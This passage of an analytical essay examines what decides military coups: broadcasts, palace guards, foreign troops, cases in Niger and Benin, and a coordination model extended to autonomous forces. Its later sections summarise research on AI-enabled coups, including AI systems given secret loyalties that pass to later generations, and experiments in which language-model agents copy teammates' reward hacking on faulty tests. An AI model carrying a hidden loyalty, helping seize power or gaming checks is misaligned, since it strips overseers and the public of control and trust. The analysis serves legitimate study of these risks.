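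Other units could easily believe the video because CAPSAT acted on it in public within hours. The unit was also famous for its part in the 2009 revolt that first brought Rajoelina to power, so officers elsewhere had a precedent in mind. After weeks of protest, many of them may have been close to defecting anyway. The appeal came before the wider defection, but it is unclear how long the others would have held out without it.

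All these signals depend on people believing what they see. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been abroad for more than two months after a stroke when the government released a video of his New Year address for 2019 to show that he was in charge. He looked stiff and strange, and some Gabonese suspected a deepfake, a fake video made with AI. A week later a few soldiers seized the state radio station and said that the address had increased doubts about his ability to govern. Loyal forces defeated them within hours, and Bongo soon appeared in person. Later examinations of the video found no proof of forgery. It was probably genuine, but it had still helped the plotters argue that Bongo was not in charge.

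Since 2016, faking a report of a coup has become easy. In December 2025, an AI-made video of a news presenter announcing a coup in France reached millions of people on Facebook. President Emmanuel Macron said that a worried African head of state had contacted him about it. French officers were unlikely to act on the video because every other source in the country contradicted it. A fake video would be more dangerous in a real coup, when soldiers have seized some stations, the networks are failing and a commander has an hour to decide. A forged video of a general could then give the coup the public leader that the Turkish plotters lacked, at least until somebody reached the real general.

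Viewers today might doubt a president's video call because they know that software can imitate his face and voice. Erdoğan's call had some protection against this doubt, since a known presenter was speaking to him live and he was standing among a crowd at Istanbul's airport before morning. Akar's refusal was not broadcast in this way, so for most of the night officers had to infer his decision from his absence.

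## What happens when guards or foreign troops fight whatever the army does?

In Turkey in 2016, police officers did much of the fighting for the government while most of the army stayed in barracks. Many rulers build armed forces outside the army to fight coups. Coups against those rulers succeed less often, partly because the guards fight back and partly because officers who expect a fight are less willing to join. But the army tends to resent a favoured guard, and some guards have overthrown the ruler they were supposed to protect. Foreign troops can also defend a ruler, though in several cases they have stood by while a friendly president fell.

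### Why rulers divide their forces

Counterbalancing means keeping separate armed bodies to check the regular army. It is one form of coup-proofing, the term for measures that protect a ruler from his own soldiers. The separate body may be a presidential guard, a party militia, an armed intelligence service or a militarised police force. To be useful against a coup, it has to be in or near the capital. It also has to take its orders from someone outside the army, because otherwise a chief of staff who joined the plotters could order it to stand down.

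Counterbalancing could defeat a coup if the separate force fights the plotters. Luttwak's handbook warns that even one formation loyal to the regime could be enough to beat them. Counterbalancing might also make plotting harder, because an army colonel has few innocent reasons to visit the head of the palace guard, whereas army officers meet each other all the time without arousing suspicion.

Guards may fight a coup to keep their jobs. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin argues that plotters can't make a believable promise to look after them, because a new ruler from the army would probably disband the guard for fear that the old ruler might use it to return.

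In the model of 100 army units, a small guard could stop a coup that would otherwise succeed. If officers stand to gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, the winning threshold is 0.5, or 50 units, so a coup that needs 40 units succeeds. Adding a guard that is certain to fight and is worth 20 army units raises the number needed to 60. That is above the threshold, so no commander joins and the guard never has to fire.

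But suppose the officers hate the guard because it gets the new rifles and the city postings. If their resentment doubles what they would gain from a successful coup, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the coup succeeds again, even though it now has to overcome the guard.

### What De Bruin found

De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that for her book on the subject she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, but she also included those who fell.

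De Bruin's main result in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) is that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. To find out why, she also examined sixteen attempts, twelve failed and four successful. Resistance, or the threat of it, explained the outcomes much better than plotters' difficulty coordinating with other forces. Military strength does not seem to account for the main result, because it was only weakly related to both coup success and counterbalancing.

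This counts less against the coordination account of coups than it first seems to, because a threat of resistance also works through expectations. In the example above, the guard saved the president because commanders expected it to fight and expected one another to be deterred. The sixteen cases also leave out any plot that collapsed because its members could not approach the guard safely. But if there were many such plots, rulers who counterbalance the army should face fewer coup attempts, and De Bruin finds that they don't.

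A coup attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new counterweight. De Bruin thinks the new force provokes the army, but she can't rule out that rulers create guards because they already see a coup coming. Baker and colleagues suggest that cause and effect may likewise be reversed in the link they found between safeguards and weaker governments. The risk also differs by type of force.

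| New force | Coup risk in the following year | Rulers De Bruin studied closely |
|---|---|---|
| Popular militia | Higher | Modibo Keïta of Mali, overthrown in 1968 |
| Intelligence service | Higher | None |
| Presidential guard | No significant change | Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, overthrown in 1966 |
| Militarised police | No significant change | Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba, both survived |

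Police may annoy soldiers less than a militia does, because police also have an ordinary job. Ghana only partly fits the table, since Nkrumah's guard was one of the army's main grievances. Four rulers are too few to settle the matter, and "no significant change" may just mean that there were too few new guards to detect an effect.

Counterweights also make it more likely that a coup will turn into a civil war, although few coups do. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to war. The same independence from the army that makes counterweights useful also creates this danger. In a united army, the losing side usually gives up once it sees which side the other units are backing, but a guard with its own commanders, weapons and reasons to fear the winners may keep fighting.

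A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) wanted a more formal account of the costs and probabilities, and said his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He considers this consistent with De Bruin's findings, which is true if preventing coups means keeping attempts from happening rather than defeating them.

### When can a ruler build one safely?

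If a new guard can provoke the coup it was meant to defeat, a ruler needs to choose carefully when to create one. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, argues that dictators wait until a coup against them has failed. He tests this with a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in counterbalancing in regimes that had survived a coup with changes over the same period in regimes that had not faced one. Failed coups led to a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing.

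That moment would suit a ruler because the most dangerous officers are in prison or abroad, and few people will object to new security measures. By the logic of Little's model, officers who have just watched the regime survive may also doubt that their colleagues would join another attempt.

Kyzym's result shows when dictators expand their guards, but not that doing so is safe. The result also makes De Bruin's finding about new counterweights harder to interpret. Countries that have just had one coup attempt are often the most likely to have another. If rulers there also tend to create new forces, the second attempt will follow the new force whether or not the force provoked it.

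### Keeping the ruler out of the plotters' hands

Presidential guards have a more specific use than the other forces, which is to keep plotters from capturing the leader. The political scientist Austin Matthews studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were significantly more likely to win. Plotters were much less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard.

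A captured leader can't call for help, and the plotters can make him resign on television. In South Vietnam in November 1960, rebel paratroopers surrounded President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace and took the radio station, the army headquarters and the airport. But the guard kept them out of the palace, which gave Diem's circle time to contact two divisions outside Saigon. Loyal officers brought their troops into the city, and the rebels surrendered.

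Diem's guard could not have beaten the rebels alone, but it held them off until other units sided with him. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh relied instead on a large national militia with bases around the country. In August 1975 a few hundred soldiers killed him at his house, and with him already dead, the militia did not fight.

The statistics may exaggerate the effect of capturing a leader, as with radio stations, because plotters who manage it were probably already winning. Diem's case is more persuasive because the rebels had taken most of their other targets.

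### Niger, 29 August 2026

General Abdourahamane Tchiani had a privileged guard and a foreign protector when soldiers attacked in Niamey. According to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), he had led the Presidential Guard for twelve years when he took power, and since then it has had the best equipment and the most comfortable postings, while regular units have lost men fighting jihadists near the borders.

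The rebels came mostly from the special forces, and some had travelled from the Tillabéri and Dosso regions, where the fighting was heavy. RFI's *Niger* (2026) reports that they captured Air Base 101, next to the capital's airport, during the night and held it until Saturday evening. They also tried to take the presidency and the state television station, but the guard drove them back.

*Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that state television went off the air for just over an hour that morning. The rebels never used it to announce anything. When the channel returned at about ten o'clock, it broadcast a statement from the defence minister that the security forces were regaining control. Tchiani had still not appeared in public by the next day. An officer in another garrison therefore had little to go on except a statement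 that the government would have issued whether or not it was winning.

The guard did less well at the air base. In *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Associated Press, 2026), Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a think tank, says that the rebels had more men there and that nobody could tell which side had control until Russian troops intervened. The troops were from Africa Corps, the Russian defence ministry force that replaced the Wagner mercenaries. It had only 200 to 300 people in Niger, but it attacked from the air as well as on the ground.

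Nasr thought a foreign force would find harsh repression easier. Soldiers stood aside in Ukraine and Georgia because they did not want to fight their own colleagues, and the Russians had no colleagues among the rebels. Russia also had its arrangements in the region to protect. A security analyst quoted in ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) said these depend heavily on the region's three military rulers.

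During the fighting, some units were moving towards the capital. Nasr could not tell whether they were coming to help the rebels or the government, according to AsiaOne's *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026). A European diplomat said the rebels were trying to rally troops stationed outside the city. In the end, no other unit joined the rebels, RFI reports.

The units on the road may have been loyal all along, or they may have been waiting to see who held the air base. If they were waiting, the Russian attack could have decided the outcome in two ways, by defeating the rebels at the base and by showing everyone else that the rebels had lost. But nobody has published an account from those units. Much of what is known about the battle comes from one analyst and from Russia's ambassador, who had good reason to praise Africa Corps.

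It is also doubtful that Africa Corps was committed in advance. The ambassador said Niger had asked for its help, and the rebels held the base for most of a day. The Russians' headquarters was in the same complex, so they may have been defending themselves as much as Tchiani. An officer who joined the uprising at two in the morning could reasonably have hoped the Russians would stay out.

Algeria's fighter jets arrived later still, after the uprising, and do not appear to have helped suppress it, according to allAfrica's *Algeria Sends Fighter Jets to Niger After a Failed Military Coup* (2026). Algeria's president said in October that he had sent them to help thwart the coup, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Algeria sent fighter jets to Niger to thwart 'coup attempt', president says* (2026). Their main effect may be on officers considering another attempt.

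The rising fits De Bruin's findings, since the guard helped to defeat it and the division between guard and army probably helped to cause it. But the rebels' main complaint seems to have been the war itself, and soldiers who were losing friends and short of ammunition might have rebelled even if the guard had been no better off. Tchiani replaced his chief of staff two weeks later, but according to the allAfrica analysis, a reshuffle at the top does nothing for men in that position.

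### Benin, 7 December 2025

In Benin the army's leaders took sides before foreign help arrived. Early on a Sunday morning, soldiers attacked President Patrice Talon's residence in Cotonou, and the Republican Guard fought them off. Other soldiers reached the state broadcaster and announced on television that a Military Committee for Refoundation, led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, had removed Talon. They complained about worsening security in the north and the neglect of fallen soldiers' families.

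Within hours, the interior minister, Alassane Seidou, said in a video that the armed forces and their commanders had stayed loyal and foiled a mutiny by a small group. Nigerian jets entered Benin's airspace that afternoon, and residents of Cotonou heard loud explosions. Nigeria's presidency said Benin had asked for air support and that the jets had helped drive the plotters out of the television station and a camp where they had regrouped. Nigerian ground troops followed. Talon appeared on television that evening, and the West African bloc ECOWAS ordered a regional force to deploy.

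Benin's government credited its own army, while Nigeria's described a larger role for its aircraft. In both accounts, the plotters had failed to capture Talon and the army's leadership had rejected them before the jets struck. Nigeria's intervention therefore can't explain why most of Benin's army stayed loyal, unless the army's officers expected it.

The plotters had little reason to expect foreign intervention, since ECOWAS had threatened to use force after the 2023 coup in Niger and never did. Nigeria's air strikes probably shortened the fighting and made it harder for the remaining rebels to bargain. They also changed what officers in the region can expect. A plotter in Cotonou and every colonel he tries to recruit now have to reckon with the Nigerian air force as well as the Republican Guard.

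### Guards who lead coups and allies who stay home

Tchiani took power in 2023 with the guard assigned to protect President Mohamed Bazoum. Reports at the time suggested that Bazoum was about to dismiss him. Five weeks later in Gabon, the head of the Republican Guard, General Brice Oligui Nguema, overthrew Ali Bongo. Both men already controlled access to the president, which is the hardest thing to gain in most coups.

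De Bruin's explanation of why guards resist coups also helps explain why they sometimes lead them. If guards fight to keep their privileges, they are loyal to the ruler only while he seems likely to preserve them. Niger's guard was built to deter the army from attacking the president. When the guard led a coup, the prospect of fighting it deterred the army from rescuing him, and the army command backed the coup, saying that it wanted to avoid a deadly battle.

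A guard can also misjudge the army. In September 2015 Burkina Faso's presidential guard arrested the interim president and prime minister. Army units from around the country marched on the capital, and the guard's leader gave up power after about a week. The guard was better armed than most of the army, but few others wanted it to rule. The government then disbanded the guard.

Other counterweights do not fight. When soldiers arrested President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta of Mali in 2020, the National Guard protected foreign embassies and otherwise stayed passive. In the Dominican Republic in 1965, after plotters arrested the president, members of the National Police joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds.

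Foreign patrons are no more dependable. France had about 1,500 soldiers in Niger in July 2023 and the United States about 1,000. Neither used them to free Bazoum, although both governments demanded his release and he was among their closest partners in the region. French troops in Gabon stayed out of the coup there as well. A patron has to consider hostages, opinion at home and its chances of working with the new rulers. France and the United States wanted to keep their bases, and fighting Niger's army would have been a poor way to do it. (They lost the bases anyway.)

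### What officers have to believe

Because the record is so mixed, a commander deciding whether to join a coup often can't be sure what the guard will do. The earlier example can include this doubt if the coup needs 40 units when the guard stands aside and 60 when it fights. By the reasoning behind the winning threshold, a commander at the cutoff treats every level of participation as equally likely, so the chance of success is 60 per cent if the guard stands aside and 40 per cent if it fights. If the guard is equally likely to do either, the average is 50 per cent, and a commander with as much to gain as to lose is indifferent.

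If the commanders all think the guard will probably fight, they stay in barracks and the coup fails. If they think it probably won't, all 100 units join, which is enough to win even if the guard does fight. In this example, the result depends only on whether the commanders expect the guard to fight, not on whether it does.

Real coups differ from the example because only some units join, and the guard's fighting then matters a great deal, as it did at the palaces in Saigon, Niamey and Cotonou. But the example still explains why a ruler gains from making the guard's loyalty visible, and why a secret promise of foreign help deters nobody. The men who attacked Talon's residence that morning did not know that Nigeria's jets were coming, so the jets could not deter them.

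It also shows that even if a ruler pays his human guards well, recruits them from his home region and stations Russians nearby, officers will still wonder whether the guards will fight during a coup. The guards may not know themselves. Bazoum's guards protected him for more than two years before they locked him in.

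## How would autonomous forces change a coup?

A ruler who can't trust human guards may want machines instead. An autonomous force consists of weapons and support systems that choose and carry out actions without a human deciding each one. In a coup, it could give one side forces that stayed on its side no matter who seemed to be winning. The advantage would go to whichever side could show that it controlled the machines, and with enough of them, that side would not need soldiers at all. Armies in late 2026 are a long way from this, and recent experiments cast some doubt on the assumption that AI systems ignore what others around them do.

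### What armies have in late 2026

Ukraine is well ahead of the United States in using ground robots. Its DELTA combat system recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy*, 2026). A later defence ministry count put the year's total above 203,000 (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*). In February, Livingstone reported that machines increasingly hold the front line itself (*'We don't have infantry'*, 2026). Russia uses ground robots too, and Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, although its General Staff has separately counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026).

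Most of these robots carry things. Even in the units with the most robots, about 19 of every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation, according to Farr's *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026), which draws on ministry data and Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Armed robots usually have a remote human gunner. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a machine-gun turret that an operator works from a tablet, sometimes in a dugout hundreds of metres away. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who built up Ukraine's drone force, launched an "Army of Robots" in September. He wants a humanoid robot in combat within six months and a Russian position taken without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026).

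The United States has fielded fewer autonomous forces than it has announced. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027, but Congress must pass legislation first (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them (Xinhua 2026, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*). MeriTalk reports that the budget of one group working on autonomous warfare would rise from $225.9 million to more than $54 billion. The army has ordered a command of its own, but the order names no leader, base or starting date (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). In August its soldiers were testing how machines could help them breach obstacles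 (Oliverio 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). Many American ground robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys (Croxton 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*).

These announcements use the word "autonomous" for very different machines. SOUTHCOM, the US command for Latin America, is setting up a body for "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned" systems, and an unmanned system may have a pilot who controls every move. For a coup, the number of machines matters less than whether anyone has to agree before they act. The operator of a remote-controlled turret can refuse an order, pretend that the tablet has failed or change sides, much as a soldier with a rifle can. A robot that delivers ammunition by itself has no operator to persuade, but it can't hold a palace. By this standard, very little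 of any army could yet fight in a coup without willing soldiers.

### How a machine differs from a soldier

The rewards and punishments that officers weigh in a coup have no effect on a machine. Plotters can't sway it with the threat of a purge or the promise of promotion, and a government can't get it to return to barracks by offering an amnesty.

Machines also don't deliberately stall. Colonel Kim Moon-sang held up helicopters in Seoul, but a clearance system that checked only whether a request came from an authorised sender would probably have let them through at once. Some of the most useful disobedience in earlier coups was delay by people who were uneasy and could find a reason to wait.

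Units in Georgia and Ukraine stood aside to avoid fighting fellow soldiers. Machines would not do this, because they have no comrades in other units or relatives in the crowd. The Russian troops who fought for Niger's ruler in August 2026 also had few such ties, but they had their own government and safety to consider.

Another difference is that machine units can be copies of one another. If 30 commanders each chose a side independently, with even odds, between 10 and 20 of them would join the plotters about 96 per cent of the time. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are less independent than this, but they seldom all move together. Thirty machine units with the same instructions would all choose the same side, so the plotters would get either all 30 or none.

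Officers can also check whether an order has the authority its sender claims, as General Juste did in Madrid in 1981. A machine obeys whoever its control system recognises, unless its designers have added an allegiance rule, which fixes whom it obeys when command is disputed. Without such a rule, anyone who gains control of the system also gains control of the machines, without having to persuade them to obey.

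### Adding machines to the model

The coordination game can include such a force. This extension of the published model is an illustration, and its numbers are not based on data. Let m be the committed share, the part of a force whose side does not depend on who seems to be winning. Suppose 30 of the army's 100 units are autonomous, so m is 0.3, and human commanders lead the other 70.

If the machines back the incumbent, a coup can recruit only from the 70. A coup that needs a share θ of the whole force then needs θ/(1 − m) of the human-led units. By the earlier reasoning, a commander at the cutoff puts the chance of success at 1 − θ/(1 − m). The commander is indifferent when this equals k/(b + k), which gives

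θ* = (1 − m)b/(b + k).

If the plotters control the machines, they start with m and need only θ − m from the human-led units. The same reasoning gives

θ* = m + (1 − m)b/(b + k).

Suppose 30 of an army's 100 units are machines, and officers have as much to gain as to lose. A coup succeeds if the share of units it needs is below 0.35 when the machines obey the incumbent, or below 0.65 when they obey the plotters, compared with 0.5 in an army without machines. A coup that needs 40 units would succeed in an ordinary army, but it fails if the machines obey the incumbent, because all 40 must then come from the 70 human-led units, which is 57 per cent of them. A coup that needs 60 units would ordinarily fail, but it succeeds if the machines obey the plotters, because it then needs only 30 of the 70, or 43 per cent.

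Officers may not know whom the machines will obey. Let q be the chance they give to the plotters. The threshold is then

θ* = qm + (1 − m)b/(b + k),

as long as the result lies between m and 1 − m. With even odds and equal stakes, it returns to 0.5. Proof of control is therefore worth 0.15 to either side, or 15 units in an army of 100. The table shows what happens with other stakes.

| Gain from winning compared with loss from failing | No machines | Machines back incumbent | Machines obey plotters | Even odds |
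|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = k/3 | 25 units | 17.5 | 47.5 | 32.5 |
| b = k | 50 units | 35 | 65 | 50 |
| b = 3k | 75 units | 52.5 | 82.5 | 67.5 |

Uncertainty about who controls the machines helps the plotters when officers are reluctant to join and helps the government when officers are keen. It has no net effect only in the middle row. When control is known, the threshold shifts by 30 units in every row, which is the machines' share of the force.

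The officers' stakes can outweigh that shift. Suppose plotters control the machines, and officers expect a ruler with a robot army to have little use for them afterwards. If this cuts the officers' gain from a coup from b = k to b = k/3, the threshold is 47.5, slightly lower than the 50 the plotters would have had without machines. A government faces the same danger. If officers resent the machines replacing them and their gain from a coup triples, the threshold is 52.5 even though the machines are loyal to the government. An unpopular palace guard can provoke the same reaction.

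### From broadcasts to control

If part of the army is autonomous, plotters have to convince human commanders that their colleagues are joining, and they also have to establish whose orders the machines will follow.

The machines' loyalty helps a side little if only that side knows about it. Suppose a coup needs 60 units and the machines will obey the plotters, but the officers think the odds of that are even. No human commander joins, because 60 is above the threshold of 50 for even odds, and the 30 machine units lose on their own. All 70 commanders would have joined if they had known. Suppose instead that the coup needs 45 units and the machines will defend the government. If the officers still think the odds are even, all 70 human-led units join and win anyway, but they would have stayed in barracks if they had seen proof that the machines were loyal to the government.

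Such proof might be easier to give than proof of a general's support. If all 30 machine units run the same instructions, officers who see one unit publicly obey the plotters learn about nearly the whole autonomous force, whereas they learn only a little about other battalions when one battalion changes sides. The government could give similar proof by showing the machines guarding parliament. Either demonstration still has to reach the human commanders, and each has to know that the others have seen it, so the television station would still have some value.

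How much autonomous forces would change a coup depends on m, the share of the force made up of machines. Once everyone knows whom the machines obey, even the most persuasive broadcast can move only the human-led units, so it can shift the threshold by at most 1 − m. A change in who controls the machines shifts it by m. If m is 0.3, an extraordinary broadcast could still matter more than control, but once machines make up over half of the force, control matters more than any broadcast.

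Plotters need no human support when m is at least θ. A regime that 30 units could overthrow would fall to the machines alone, and officers would join because the result was already certain. If overthrowing a regime took more than 30 units but fewer than 65, the plotters would still need people, and in the model they would get them. That middle range shrinks as m grows. With m at 0.8 and equal stakes, machines alone could defeat any regime that took up to 80 units to overthrow, and human officers would make a difference only between 80 and 90.

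### One large player among many

A model of currency crises has almost the same structure. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) takes the global game in which traders attack a fixed exchange rate and adds one trader much bigger than the rest. The title refers to the financier George Soros. Attacking costs t and brings in 1 if the currency falls, so b is 1 − t and k is t. The large trader controls a share λ of the money, which corresponds to m.

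The large trader's effect depends on whether the others see him move and how much he knows. Suppose he moves first in full view, but has much worse information than they do. The threshold is then λ + (1 − λ)(1 − t) if he attacks and (1 − λ)(1 − t) if he doesn't. With λ at 0.3 and t at 0.5, these are 0.65 and 0.35, the same as in the machine example and for the same reason. Because he is badly informed, the other traders learn from his decision only what he will do, and nothing about the strength of the central bank. Soldiers likewise learn nothing about the strength of the regime from a committed machine's side, because its designers or controllers chose that side for other reasons.

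If nobody sees the badly informed trader move, he doesn't affect the threshold as long as λ is no more than t. With these numbers the threshold stays at 0.5, because at that point the small traders think he is as likely to attack as not. The small traders are then like officers who are unsure whom the machines will obey.

Corsetti and colleagues find that when the large trader is visible and much better informed, the others follow him blindly and his size no longer matters. The currency falls whenever he attacks and an attack could work. A small autonomous force could have the same influence if officers thought the system directing it could tell who was going to win. They would then follow its judgement regardless of how many units it controlled.

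The evidence from real markets is less clear than the model. Corsetti and colleagues report that an international study group could not agree on whether large traders played a pivotal role in the Asian crisis. An earlier International Monetary Fund study concluded that hedge funds moved after other investors. The large trader in the model also decides whether an attack is worthwhile, whereas a committed machine force stays on its side even when that side is bound to lose.

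### Machines loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that autonomous forces could remove an old check on power. Even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions, and any of these people can hesitate or refuse. If machines loyal to one person could fully replace the soldiers, that person would no longer need anyone's agreement.

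Forethought expects armies to be cautious and doesn't expect them to openly choose machines that would obey a head of state's illegal orders, but it sees several ways they could end up with them. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can plausibly insist that machines obey his orders. It is also hard to write instructions for a constitutional crisis in which two authorities disagree about the law. A machine that could refuse a general's order would need to judge when the general was wrong, and many officers would not trust it to do so. During a war, a government could set all these doubts aside. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders.

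Autonomous forces would remove the kind of resistance President Yoon met in South Korea, where his field commanders delayed and evaded his orders. Robot troops that put his orders first would have gone into the chamber, and he would not have needed many of them because the people inside were lawmakers and staff.

The case also shows that machines loyal to the president can help a democracy prevent a coup by its generals but make the president himself more dangerous. In the model, these machines lower the threshold for a coup against him from 50 units to 35. If he attempts a self-coup, he is the attacker, and the same machines raise his threshold from 50 to 65.

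The loyalty might also be secret. Forethought describes AI systems that appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Senior people at AI companies are the most likely to arrange this. A chief executive could have the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations and eventually to the weapons they design for the army. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims. In 2025, though, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and it expects detection methods to improve too. The danger is greatest if one company gets so far ahead that no outside auditor can check its work.

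Machines that are secretly loyal to the plotters don't help win over human officers while the secret holds. If officers think the machines are loyal to the government, the threshold is 35, even if the machines will really obey the plotters. Secret loyalty matters most when the machines could win alone, or when it is revealed during the coup and officers suddenly have to revise their view of who is ahead. Forethought also considers the possibility that an outsider could hijack autonomous forces.

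A coup would not need every machine to be disloyal. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, the host suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems were as varied in their loyalties as people are. Davidson replied that 10 per cent could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In the model's terms, θ would be 0.1 or less, because nobody would resist. This is a reasonable possibility, but it depends mainly on the 90 per cent staying inactive. Machines that do nothing in every crisis help whoever moves first, just as human battalions do when they wait in barracks.

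Forethought supports its case by noting that a few battalions have often been enough for a coup. Those battalions usually won because human officers elsewhere stayed out or joined them, rather than by defeating the rest of the army. Davidson uses Singh's theory to explain this in the AXRP interview, saying that one third of an army could not defeat two thirds that knew they were all on the same side. The precedent therefore applies to a few battalions of machines only if human officers react to them as they would to a few battalions of men. They might not, because a colonel can hope for a post in another colonel's government but may expect nothing from a leader who has just shown that he doesn't need human officers.

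AI could also help plotters without using force. Forethought suggests that if officers came to rely on one AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could have it tell all of them at the same time to support the coup. By the logic of the well-informed trader, this could work better than a captured television station, since officers would already trust the source. It would work less well once any of them suspected the advice was one-sided. Each officer would also receive the advice privately and have to guess whether the others had received the same.

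### Do machines follow the crowd?

This assumes that the machines stay on the same side whatever others do. That is plausible for a simple system that checks an order and carries it out, but less certain for AI agents, which are programs that are built on language models, plan their own steps, and often work in teams.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether such agents copy one another's misconduct. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. In many experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submitted code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The table gives results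 from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 20% |
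| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The model and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout, but the agents saw different information about how others had behaved and how the system had treated that behaviour. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. After one planted agent began to cheat, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

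If autonomous weapons behaved like this, the committed share would not really be committed. If the 30 machine units joined a coup in the same proportion as the human-led ones, they would count as ordinary units in the model, and the threshold would go back to 50. If all 30 joined as soon as they saw a few units join without being stopped, they would help the plotters as much as machines the plotters controlled, and the threshold would be 65. A government that had tested each machine by itself might have no warning of either outcome. Vaid similarly recommends that AI developers test agents where they can see one another's graded work.

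But Vaid's tasks differed from a coordination game because an agent's chance of passing did not depend on how many others cheated, so the agents weren't trying to pick the winning side. They seem to have treated acceptance by the system as permission to cheat. Among lone agents who read only a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 among agents with an empty record and no such sentence. A teammate's cheat also showed agents how to cheat, which may be why many copied even a rejected one. Soldiers can also take a colleague's unpunished disobedience as permission, but that is different from working out which side will win.

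Not every model copied the cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. That suggests developers can build agents that resist copying, although Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. Cheating also did not always persist. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A weapon with a narrow control program and no access to a shared record would have nothing to copy, so the results matter most for a future force in which language-model agents plan operations together and read one another's reports.

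### The people who remain

Even a largely autonomous army would need people to repair machines, charge batteries, supply parts and run data links. Vincent reports that the Pentagon is creating new military careers for this work. Patrick Tucker (2026), in *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, quotes a Special Forces training chief who thinks battlefield autonomy demands more than drone pilots and mechanics. A ruler who lost all these people's cooperation would eventually be unable to use the machines.

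Technicians' influence might come later, though, and coups are short. The Spanish coup lasted less than eighteen hours, and Yoon's martial law less than a night. A machine that left its depot in working order could operate for that long without a mechanic. Technicians could do more to make a new regime unworkable in the following weeks than to stop the coup on the first night, although plotters who foresaw that trouble might be deterred.

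Plotters would also have fewer people to win over. If they needed only five people to control the machines, the earlier 2 per cent risk of betrayal by each would give them a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with about one in three if they had to approach fifty. But a single refusal among the five could stop the whole plan, while a plot with fifty members can usually go ahead without one of them.

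As another check, Forethought recommends that armies use several independent developers and that no single person control enough machines for a coup. Suppose that three companies each supply ten of the 30 machine units, and that each company's ten have an independent one-in-two chance of all obeying the plotters rather than the government. The chance that the plotters get all 30 is then one in eight, compared with one in two if a single company supplied them all. The benefit disappears if all three companies build on the same AI model, or if one office gives orders to all the machines.

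A visible commitment may also prevent coups from starting. Corsetti and colleagues note that a large trader who would lose from a devaluation makes currency attacks less likely, the opposite of the large trader's effect in their model. Machines that officers know to be loyal to the constitution could likewise deter coups, and more reliably than a human guard whose privileges might one day depend on a different ruler. Officers would have to believe in the machines' loyalty beforehand, and that loyalty would have to survive a change in who gave the orders. If plotters did gain control of a force that everyone had counted on to stop them, the threshold would rise from 35 to 65.

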